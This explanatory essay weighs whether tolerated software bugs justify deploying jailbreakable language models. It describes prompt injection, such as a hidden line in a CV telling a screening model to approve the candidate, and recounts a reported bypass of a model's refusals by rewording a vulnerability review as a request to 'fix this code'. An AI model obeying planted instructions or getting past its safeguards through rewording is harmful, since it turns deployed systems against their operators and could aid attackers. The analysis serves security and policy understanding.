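# Whether tolerated bugs in ordinary software justify deploying language models that can be jailbroken

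## Software vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Power grids, hospitals and banks run on software that almost certainly contains undiscovered flaws, some of which would let an attacker in. Governments and companies know this and run the software anyway. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a weakness that looks similar. An input with the right wording, called a jailbreak, can sometimes get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some people argue that because society is right to run critical systems on software with unknown bugs, the possibility of jailbreaks should not prevent anyone from deploying a language model.

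The argument from tolerated bugs relies on a similarity between jailbreaks and flaws in code. Security engineers have had decades to agree on terms for flaws in code, but the terms for attacks on language models are only a few years old and people still confuse them. It is therefore easiest to begin with a software flaw that every security engineer knows.

### A flaw in a search box

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in ways its makers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner forbids.

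SQL injection is the usual small example. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. *CWE-89*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that lets users search a list of their own items by name. The program puts whatever the user typed between two quotation marks and sends the database a command that amounts to "list the items that belong to this user and have this name". This works for most names. A search for O'Reilly fails because the database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and cannot interpret the rest, though to the user this is only a bug.

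An attacker can use this bug to change the database command. If an apostrophe ends the name early, the database treats whatever the attacker types after it as part of the command. In MITRE's example, a few extra words make the search condition true for every row, so the database returns everybody's items. Other words would delete the table. The bug was a vulnerability even before anyone attacked it, and the text the attacker types is an exploit, meaning a working method of using a vulnerability.

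A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability or blocks its use. Here the programmer rewrites a line or two so that the program sends the command and the user's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as a name to look up, whatever characters it contains. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before the software's maker has a patch, so called because the maker has had zero days to deal with it.

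The same mistake turns up in many unrelated programs, so engineers group vulnerabilities with one root cause into a vulnerability class. SQL injection is one class, and memory corruption, where a program writes data outside the space set aside for it, is another. MITRE records that in 2008 attackers compromised a large number of web servers with the same piece of text, which worked against many different programs. After attackers used an SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer product against thousands of organisations, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). They urged software makers to remove the entire class from their products, which is feasible because a database can keep commands and data apart.

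Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given publicly disclosed vulnerabilities their own identifiers and records so that professionals can be sure "they are discussing the same issue", according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the process in *CVEs and the NVD Process*. A finder reports the flaw, an authorised organisation checks the report and assigns the identifier, and the maker may dispute it. For vulnerabilities within the scope of its own database, NIST then adds the affected products, the weakness class and, if the record lacks one, a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

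CVSS scores rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 and help people decide what to fix first. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Risk depends on where the software runs, who wants to attack it and what other defenses are in place. A flaw scored 5 in a program that sets drug doses may be more dangerous than one scored 9 on a laptop kept in a locked drawer.

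Both tools are based on the assumption that each flaw can be counted and located in a named product. Jailbreaks fit this assumption less well because of how a language model acquires its behaviour.

### Where a model's refusals come from

A language model is software. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) notes that AI inherits many weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, such as dependence on other people's components. But a model's reply to a request depends mainly on its weights, billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand. In the first phase of training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In the process, the model learns chemistry, medicine and programming, along with some abilities its developer doesn't want it to have.

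The developer later trains the model further, on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This training rewards refusals of dangerous requests, among other answers, so the model will normally decline to explain how to build a bomb. The refusal comes from a tendency in the weights, which is most dependable for requests that resemble those in the training. No line of code forbids the explanation in the way that a correctly written query keeps one user out of another user's items. The model usually still has the knowledge it declines to share, and NIST notes that attackers can target this added training to bring the unwanted capabilities back.

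Developers therefore put further safeguards around the model. One is a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that a harmful request then has to get past several machine-learning systems instead of one. The AI company Anthropic lists access controls and later monitoring as additional safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5.

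Many questions about computer security could come from either an attacker or a defender. To be surer of stopping attackers, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it would prefer to allow. Classifiers also learn what to block from examples, much as the model learned to refuse, and NIST warns that such detectors are themselves open to attack and may fail together with the models they monitor.

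### The user as attacker, and the outsider

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. In software terms, the jailbreak is an exploit, and the vulnerability is the gap in the weights or classifiers that allows it to work. CNAS, like many others, calls the jailbreak itself a "vulnerability". This looser usage is harmless in conversation, but it obscures the possibility that a developer blocks one jailbreak without fixing the underlying gap.

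Jailbreaks vary in how many forbidden behaviours they unblock. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of them. CNAS gives the example of a text from ChatGPT's early days that users could attach to almost any request, whether it concerned hacking, weapons or sex. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few behaviours.

In June 2026, days after the release of Fable 5, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak. The Commerce Department considered it more serious and barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then withdrew the model from everyone, but has since restored access. A jailbreak that unlocks only one subject can still be dangerous if that subject is dangerous. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How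 to Fix It* also makes this point. The industry has begun to draft severity scales for such cases.

In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model acts against its operator or user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so, even though the candidate never had access to the system and the recruiter asked for nothing improper.

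Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that text that should be treated as data works as a command. But a database lets programmers send commands and data through separate channels, whereas a language model screening job applications receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are easy to confuse. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST's terms don't resolve the confusion, because they include both "indirect prompt injection", in which a third party is the attacker, and a "direct" kind, in which the user is. Limiting "prompt injection" to third-party attacks is more useful here because it separates two sets of victims.

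With a jailbreak, the user wants the output, which may itself be harmful, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. The people harmed may have no connection to the model. For example, Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block help with cyberattacks on power supplies, water systems and medical devices, among other things. If they fail, a hospital that has never installed a language model could be harmed.

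Prompt injection turns a deployed system against its owner or users, and NIST notes that in many cases the victim is the person using the model. The model's output can be harmless in itself. A classifier that looks for weapons recipes or malware would not stop "Approve for interview", and the damage occurs when the recruiter's system acts on those words. A developer could therefore make a model very hard to jailbreak and still leave the businesses that build on it exposed to prompt injection.

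The split has exceptions. If a company puts a model with access to its records on a public website, a visitor can jailbreak the model and use it to exploit those records. The attacker is then a user, and the victim is the company. NIST lists manipulating a model's tools among the aims of hostile users, alongside getting forbidden text. Kumari writes in *Explained*, an article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, that the practical difference lies in access. A jailbroken chatbot that can only talk yields harmful text, while one connected to databases and company software can do considerably more. A successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anyone has broken into the company.

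### Three ways into a hospital

A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cut off an essential service. This definition is based on consequences, so it differs from "critical software" in US federal rules, which includes, for instance, programs that run with elevated privileges. A hospital has both critical systems and non-critical ones, such as the canteen till. A language model can play different roles in the critical ones, as the following cases illustrate.

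Suppose first that the model advises a person. A doctor describes a patient, the model suggests a diagnosis or a dose, and the doctor decides. A jailbreak gains an attacker little here, since a doctor who meant harm would already have access to the drugs. The more likely problem is that a tired doctor accepts a wrong answer. The doctor can catch the model's errors before they affect the patient, but this protection is only as good as the doctor's attention and knowledge.

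The risk is different when the hospital uses the model to read untrusted content. The model might summarise referral letters, emails from patients and files from other clinics before staff read them. The main worry here is prompt injection, which can happen even if all the hospital's own users are honest, because outsiders write part of the model's input. A hidden line in a letter could lead the model to leave an allergy out of the summary or mark a routine case as urgent. Staff would see a tidy summary and have no particular reason to open the original.

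When the model acts as a controller, it adjusts an infusion pump, reorders the operating list or sends prescriptions to the pharmacy without anyone approving each step. Mistakes take effect at once, whether or not there is an attacker. David C measures the impact of a prompt injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. A hospital can apply that test before it buys anything, by asking what a hostile stranger could do with the controls of the pump.

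A model can also end up both reading untrusted content and controlling a system, often without anyone having planned it. For example, a hospital may install a model to summarise its post and later let it book treatment based on what it reads. Anyone who can send the hospital a letter may then be able to influence which treatments are booked.

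## The argument from tolerated bugs and the people who make it

A hospital that would hesitate to let a language model control its infusion pumps already lets ordinary software do so, and nobody believes that software is flawless. Some defenders of language models point this out, usually in a sentence or two. Stated in full, their argument has four premises.

1. Critical systems run on software with undiscovered bugs that attackers could exploit.
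2. Running those systems is justified.
3. A model's openness to jailbreaks is no worse than those bugs in the respects that matter.
4. If one risk is justified, then another risk that is no worse, and that comes with comparable benefits and safeguards, is justified too.

Therefore the possibility of jailbreaks is no bar to deploying a language model.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is the value judgement that hospitals with flawed software do more good than hospitals with none. Most of the difficulty lies in premise 3, a factual comparison, because jailbreaks and bugs could differ in how easily people find them, how well the maker can repair them and how much harm they do. Premise 4 is a demand for consistency.

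### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"No bar to deployment" can mean that a jailbreak does not by itself disqualify a model or, more strongly, that deploying jailbreakable models in critical systems is justified. Because the phrase fits both claims, it is easy to prove the weaker one and then talk as if the stronger one had been proved.

The weak conclusion follows from little more than premises 1 and 2. Hospital software has exploitable flaws and hospitals are right to use it, so a rule against using any system with such a flaw is wrong, whether or not jailbreaks are worse than bugs.

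An opponent could fall back on a narrower rule, such as that nobody should deploy a system whose flaws its maker cannot fully repair. Premises 1 and 2 don't refute that rule, but it still looks too strict. A museum might run a small model that answers questions about opening hours, knows no dangerous chemistry and has no access to other systems. A visitor who jailbreaks it might get it to write something rude about the museum. Taking the model down on principle would be odd, so the weak conclusion seems to hold even without the comparison to software.

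The strong conclusion depends on all four premises and on evidence that the benefits and safeguards are comparable in the case at hand. A bank cannot operate without its payment software, while a model that drafts replies to customers saves staff some time, so the two would not be equally worth running even if their flaws were equally bad. Premise 3 would also have to cover prompt injection, since a hospital may worry more about a hidden instruction in a referral letter than about a jailbreak by its own staff.

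Another gap in the argument is that Premise 4 compares the new risk with the old one. Hospitals mostly add models to their existing software instead of replacing it, so they face both risks. If the software carries a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year and the model adds an independent 1%, the total chance is almost 2%.

### The argument in reverse

Some of the same premises can support a demand for better software. Suppose a hospital's safety officer is certain that nobody should let a jailbreakable model run a ventilator. She also accepts premises 3 and 4, that jailbreaks are no worse than software bugs and that the model's benefits and safeguards match those of the software. She then has to accept that if tolerating the bugs is justified, using the model is too. Because she rejects using the model, she has to give up premise 2 and conclude that the bugs shouldn't be tolerated either.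 She asks the ventilator's manufacturer to meet a higher standard.

She would have some official support. CISA and the FBI did not treat the existing level of flaws as acceptable in 2024, when they asked software makers to eliminate SQL injection.

A person can run the argument in either direction, depending on whether they are surer that hospitals are right to use their software or that models should be kept out of hospitals. Most people are probably surer about the software, because the alternative is to close the hospitals. But a hospital can be right to keep using its ventilators even if the manufacturer was wrong to sell them with a flaw it knew how to avoid. If premise 2 is true only in the sense that hospitals must make do with what they have, it does little to justify releasing a new model, because the developer is in the manufacturer's position and no patient depends on its product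 yet.

### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

The argument became a practical matter in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. The question was whether a company could offer a powerful model to the public when someone had found a way around its safeguards. To win, Anthropic needed to establish more than the weak conclusion but less than the strong one.

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to prevent ordinary users from using those abilities.

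Anthropic says that testers inside and outside the company had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. But CNAS points to a passage in the company's own documentation about the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days.

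Outsiders also soon claimed successes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a hacker who announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch and Anthropic's response that it was not a real one. 0DIN, a firm that collects jailbreaks from researchers, says eleven techniques already in its catalogue worked within hours of release. This is 0DIN's own count, and the firm sells protection against such attacks.

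The claim that mattered came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the matter, and the agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails.

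Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a national security threat without explaining it. The Commerce Department's order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using either model without government approval. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that US export law treats giving a technology to a noncitizen as an export even inside the country, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to Fable 5.

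Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use. She also quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. If he is right, some organisations had started to depend on the model within days. Dependence is a large part of why people accept flaws in hospital software, and it could also make a flawed model harder to withdraw.

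A group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter on 14 June. In it they asked the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order, SC Media reports. By 16 June more than 125 people had signed it, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from the people who find and fix software flaws, while attackers would carry on with other models.

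In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked what facts supported a finding of "military intelligence end use", the ground in the rule they believed the department had relied on (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*). They understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence. They also asked whether other models, still on sale, had the same capability.

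On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier trained against the Amazon technique. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Bove (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

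### What the Amazon researchers got the model to do

The most detailed outside account of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for handling vulnerability reports. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

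By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". In several more steps, partly by hand, they turned the output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn notes that an attacker could therefore use a request to repair code to locate weaknesses in someone else's software. A test script can also help an attacker, because one way to test a patch is to try the attack it is supposed to stop.

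Moussouris thought that defenders needed this behaviour because they have to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes. She concluded that it "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Her objection differs from the argument from tolerated bugs, because people who make that argument admit that the jailbreak is a flaw and say that we accept similar flaws in ordinary software, while Moussouris denied that there was a flaw.

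Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on what the safeguards were for. Fable 5 blocked a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it, which fits the usual definition. But Anthropic has since explained that it doesn't want to block the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities, and it treats finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as low-risk. On this account, the researchers got past a safeguard, but they reached work that Anthropic had blocked mainly out of caution.

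Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the findings as "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then it had repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, down to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

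These tests are good evidence that the technique unlocked no special capability, although Anthropic ran them in its own defence. The open letter adds limited evidence because, although its signatories know from their own work that other models can find bugs, Moussouris acknowledged that they had not read the Amazon report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

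### Whether the government demanded a perfect model

Anthropic's main argument against the order was that a standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It wrote that narrow jailbreaks work against every safeguard in the industry and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. The company suspected that no developer can build a model that resists every jailbreak.

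This is a good argument for the weak conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, takes the same view. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he objected to a suggestion in the press that Anthropic could simply make its models impossible to jailbreak. His reason was that people can jailbreak any model.

The think tank CNAS accepts that jailbreaks are "fundamental to machine learning" because a model that learns from examples what to refuse never learns exactly where to draw the line. It wants the government to ask how much risk each jailbreak creates. It lists cutting off public access as a possible response to a serious one, and does not conclude that developers may release whatever they like.

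However, the administration was probably not asking for a perfect model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave its side in a post on Saturday 13 June. According to Nolan's report of the post, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware adds that Sacks said the order was issued reluctantly and that he wanted it lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

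If Sacks is right, Anthropic was answering a demand that nobody had made. Premise 1 is about undiscovered bugs, but the Amazon jailbreak was a known flaw. When someone reports a serious flaw in ordinary software, people expect the maker to do something about it. So an official can accept the whole comparison with software and still ask for a repair.

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company for failing to take the request seriously, while a source close to Anthropic said that it had never refused to fix anything and had received no details. These accounts don't entirely conflict, because a company can decline to take down a product within 90 minutes and still be willing to repair it. But a developer can hardly repair a flaw that nobody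 has described to it. If the government did withhold the details on Friday afternoon, Sacks's "fix or withdraw" left Anthropic no real option but to withdraw.

In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, the AI researcher Goertzel instead took the government's condition for restoring Fable 5 to be that nobody could jailbreak the model. The outcome suggests the condition was less strict, because the government lifted the controls even though Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases rather than all of them.

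The same outcome partly supports Moussouris's argument. Anthropic could block the technique, so in that narrow sense there was a fix. But Anthropic says the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is the burden on defenders that Moussouris had predicted.

### No worse than what?

Anthropic also argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This reasoning has the form of premise 4, but it starts from tolerated models instead of tolerated software, which makes the comparison easier to test. It is hard to say whether a jailbreak is worse than a flaw in a bank's payment system, but anyone with the Amazon report can give the same code to GPT-5.5 and see what it finds. Anthropic has since used this idea in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which assigns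 the lowest rating to a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools.

The argument starts from a weak baseline. Hospitals have used software for decades, long enough to see what it does for patients and how often it fails. The models Anthropic used for comparison had been on the market for a few months or years, and their release does not show that companies were right to release them. "Comparable" could also mean slightly worse, and after a series of slightly worse models, the latest could be much worse than the first.

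An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic focused on how little the jailbreak had got out of Fable 5, while officials focused on what the safeguards held back. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get round the safeguards, so could foreign adversaries.

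Some officials went further, telling Fox Business that the workaround had opened up the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) also reports that they believed it unlocked dangerous capabilities. If they were right, the comparison with Haiku 4.5 would be irrelevant. But the published evidence is against them. Moussouris's reading of the report and Anthropic's tests both indicate that the technique gave access only to routine work. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the change. The NSA may have known something it could not publish, but the reports give only its conclusion.

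The officials' more modest worry is harder to dismiss, because a small gap in a safeguard is some evidence of larger ones, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Minor jailbreaks are little cause for concern in a weak model, which has few dangerous capabilities to expose, but the next jailbreak of Fable 5 might be far more serious than the last.

A jailbroken model of this kind might help people exploit the bugs in premise 1. Those bugs have been tolerable partly because finding and using them takes scarce skill, which the model would make less scarce. A jailbreak can therefore increase the risk from ordinary bugs, the same risk people cite to excuse jailbreaks. The signatories of the open letter drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They wrote that AI had been finding bugs and writing exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year,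 so attackers already had this help and defenders needed it too. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, mtslive compares this to an old dispute in computer security over whether to publish software flaws, in which people learned that keeping flaws secret has dangers too.

Everyone in the dispute had interests beyond the technical question. Anthropic was losing sales of its newest product and, as Fox Business noted, had filed confidentially to go public. The administration was already fighting the company over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the government's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. He accepted that export limits on models might sometimes be warranted if they followed clear rules. Anthropic, too, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and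 transparent legal process.

### A concession in a footnote

Anthropic compared language models with ordinary software in a footnote to its post of 30 June. It wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and added that "no piece of software is immune to vulnerabilities". It also acknowledged in the footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally "more straightforwardly discovered and patched than LLM jailbreaks".

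The concession counts against premise 3, since jailbreaks could be worse than bugs in both ease of discovery and ease of repair. It is also more credible than most of what Anthropic wrote that month, because the company had strong commercial reasons to leave it out. It doesn't affect the weak conclusion, but anyone defending the strong one would have to show that jailbreaks make up for these disadvantages in other ways, perhaps by doing less harm or costing more to find.

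Goertzel doubts that they always do less harm. He accepts the basic comparison, noting that nobody can make a house burglar-proof. He thinks it mostly holds for hacking, because the damage is usually limited and recoverable, and the owner patches the system, which makes the next attack harder. He is less hopeful about engineered pathogens, because an attacker has to succeed only once and nobody can patch a pathogen after its release. Goertzel develops a rival kind of AI and uses the Fable affair to promote it, but his distinction between hacking and pathogens doesn't depend on that project. It implies that premise 3 could be true of a model's help with hacking but false of its help with biology, and a universal jailbreak might unblock both.

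## On what terms critical systems tolerate software bugs

Premise 1 of the argument from tolerated bugs, that critical systems run on flawed software, is true but vague. A hospital's word processor and the software in its infusion pumps almost certainly both contain bugs. But the hospital expects far fewer bugs in the pumps, and it wants something to protect the patient when one appears. Anyone who defends deploying jailbreakable models by comparing them to ordinary software has to say which software they mean and what its makers and owners do about the bugs.

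### Office software and flight software

Companies knowingly ship office and web programs with bugs and fix the bugs later. A 2019 column in ;login:, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, combines a rate of 40 flaws per thousand lines of code with the security company Veracode's figure of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. At those rates, a million-line program would have 40,000 flaws, of which about 100 would be vulnerabilities.

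Browser makers take more care than most software makers because a browser runs code from any website its user visits. Even so, *The zero-days are numbered*, from Firefox maker Mozilla, acknowledges that the industry long regarded eliminating all exploits as unrealistic. Mozilla instead tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would not use them casually.

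Flight software has to meet a stricter standard, DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept as a way to show that a program is fit to fly. Engineers first assign the software a level based on what would happen if it failed, from level A if the plane would crash to level E if there would be no effect on safety. Developers have to meet 71 objectives for level A software, 26 for level D, and none for level E.

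At level A, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and the pump is on, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change the outcome. For many of the objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

Regulators also set targets for how often an airliner's systems may fail. A failure that would cause a crash should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The limit is one in ten million hours for hazardous failures and one in 100,000 for major ones. These targets apply to complete systems, and DO-178C sets no separate failure rate for software, partly because nobody can test a program long enough to observe a rate that low. Engineers instead rely on a strict development process and accept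 that some bugs may survive it.

The process also depends on judging the consequences correctly at the start. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program, MCAS, that could push the nose down. Boeing rated a fault in it as less than catastrophic and let it act on one sensor at a time. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, although the program had worked as specified.

IEC 61508 is the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates. For a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. If a chemical plant needs its shutdown system once in ten years and the system fails once in 1,000 demands, the plant can expect an unprotected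 emergency about once in 10,000 years. For systems that work continuously, level 4 allows between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion.

As in aviation, the numbers apply to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve. Software engineers meet their part of the standard by using the methods it recommends, and the recommendations are stronger at higher levels.

Both sets of numbers describe accidental failures, so low rates do not by themselves show that a system can withstand an attack. A bug that needs a rare combination of inputs may never cause an accident, but an attacker who knows the combination can supply it every time. Aviation therefore has a separate security standard, DO-326A, and IEC 61508 calls for a security analysis where an attack is foreseeable.

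### Keeping one bug from becoming a disaster

Some bugs will survive any development process, so engineers design systems to limit the harm a single bug can do, for example by isolating components from one another. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, a compartment with few permissions. Mozilla explains that an attacker who exploits a bug in the code that displays pages then needs another bug to get out of the sandbox. A chemical plant can keep its emergency shutdown on separate equipment from its everyday controls, so that a fault in the controls doesn't disable the shutdown.

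Redundancy means having more than one component to do the same job. It works well against wear, because parts rarely wear out at the same moment, but two computers running the same program have the same bugs. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the backup navigation computer and the main one failed within a fraction of a second of each other. Both had tried to store a number too large for the space available. Airbus reduces this risk by using flight-control computers that have different hardware and run software written by separate teams.

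Some systems can also fail safe, meaning that they go into a harmless state when something goes wrong. A railway signal can turn red, and a factory robot can stop. An aircraft in flight has no such state, and a ventilator that switches itself off may kill the patient. These systems need a backup or a person who can take over, such as a nurse who squeezes a bag by hand to keep the patient breathing.

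Manual fallback limited the damage from a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015. Attackers took over computers at three electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. This worked because the breakers could still be operated manually and staff still knew how to do it, neither of which might be true of a more automated grid.

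### How many flaws attackers use

Defenders also count on attackers ignoring most flaws. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It gained 245 entries in 2025 and ended the year with 1,484, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. A copy on GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* lists 1,629 entries.

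Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* puts the number of published vulnerabilities at more than 318,000 in June 2026. CISA's catalogue therefore contains about 0.5% of them, the same share that the research firm Cyentia gives in *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*. But Cyentia also found that the catalogue omits 94% of the vulnerabilities for which there is evidence of exploitation. If so, as many as 8% of published vulnerabilities could have been exploited.

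Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, uses a broader count kept by his employer VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. He counts 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those months, down from 2.7% in late 2023. The exploited and published groups only partly overlap, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. Attackers seem to use between one in 200 and one in 12 published vulnerabilities, depending on who is counting and how.

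The ratio has fallen because AI tools that find bugs have helped publications grow much faster than attacks. Empirical Security reports that disclosures more than tripled in 2026, while the number of exploited flaws did not rise as fast. Garrity cautions that it is too early to know whether attacks will catch up.

Defenders can also predict fairly well which flaws attackers will choose. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that, with an earlier version of EPSS, an organisation that fixed only the flaws scored at 10% or more would have covered 80% of the exploited ones, and attackers used about half of the flaws it would have fixed. By contrast, Empirical Security points out that fixing every flaw with a severity score of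 7 or more means working on over half of all published vulnerabilities.

The US government has made this selective approach official policy. A June 2026 directive from CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly, in as little as three days for the most urgent, and let them defer work on lower-risk ones. So people tolerate known bugs that attackers seem unlikely to use, as well as the undiscovered bugs in premise 1.

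These figures are weaker evidence about undiscovered bugs, since nobody can count flaws that no one has reported. Attackers sometimes find a flaw first. In Garrity's data, 23% of newly exploited vulnerabilities showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, too early for most owners to have installed a patch. The low overall rate is also partly a result of patching, because attackers have less reason to use a flaw that most owners have fixed, so 1.4% understates the danger of a bug that nobody repairs.

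### Whether fixing bugs uses them up

Security experts have argued for more than twenty years about whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities makes software safer. The answer depends on how many vulnerabilities the software has. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, compares removing one flaw from six with removing one from six thousand. Every repair leaves attackers noticeably fewer flaws to find if vulnerabilities are sparse, but if they are dense, attackers can just use another one.

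Geer thought software vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy every one on the market and have them all fixed. Bruce Schneier discussed this proposal in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014) and thought vulnerabilities were plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others. If so, removing the easily found ones, or a whole class such as SQL injection, would improve security even if many harder ones remained.

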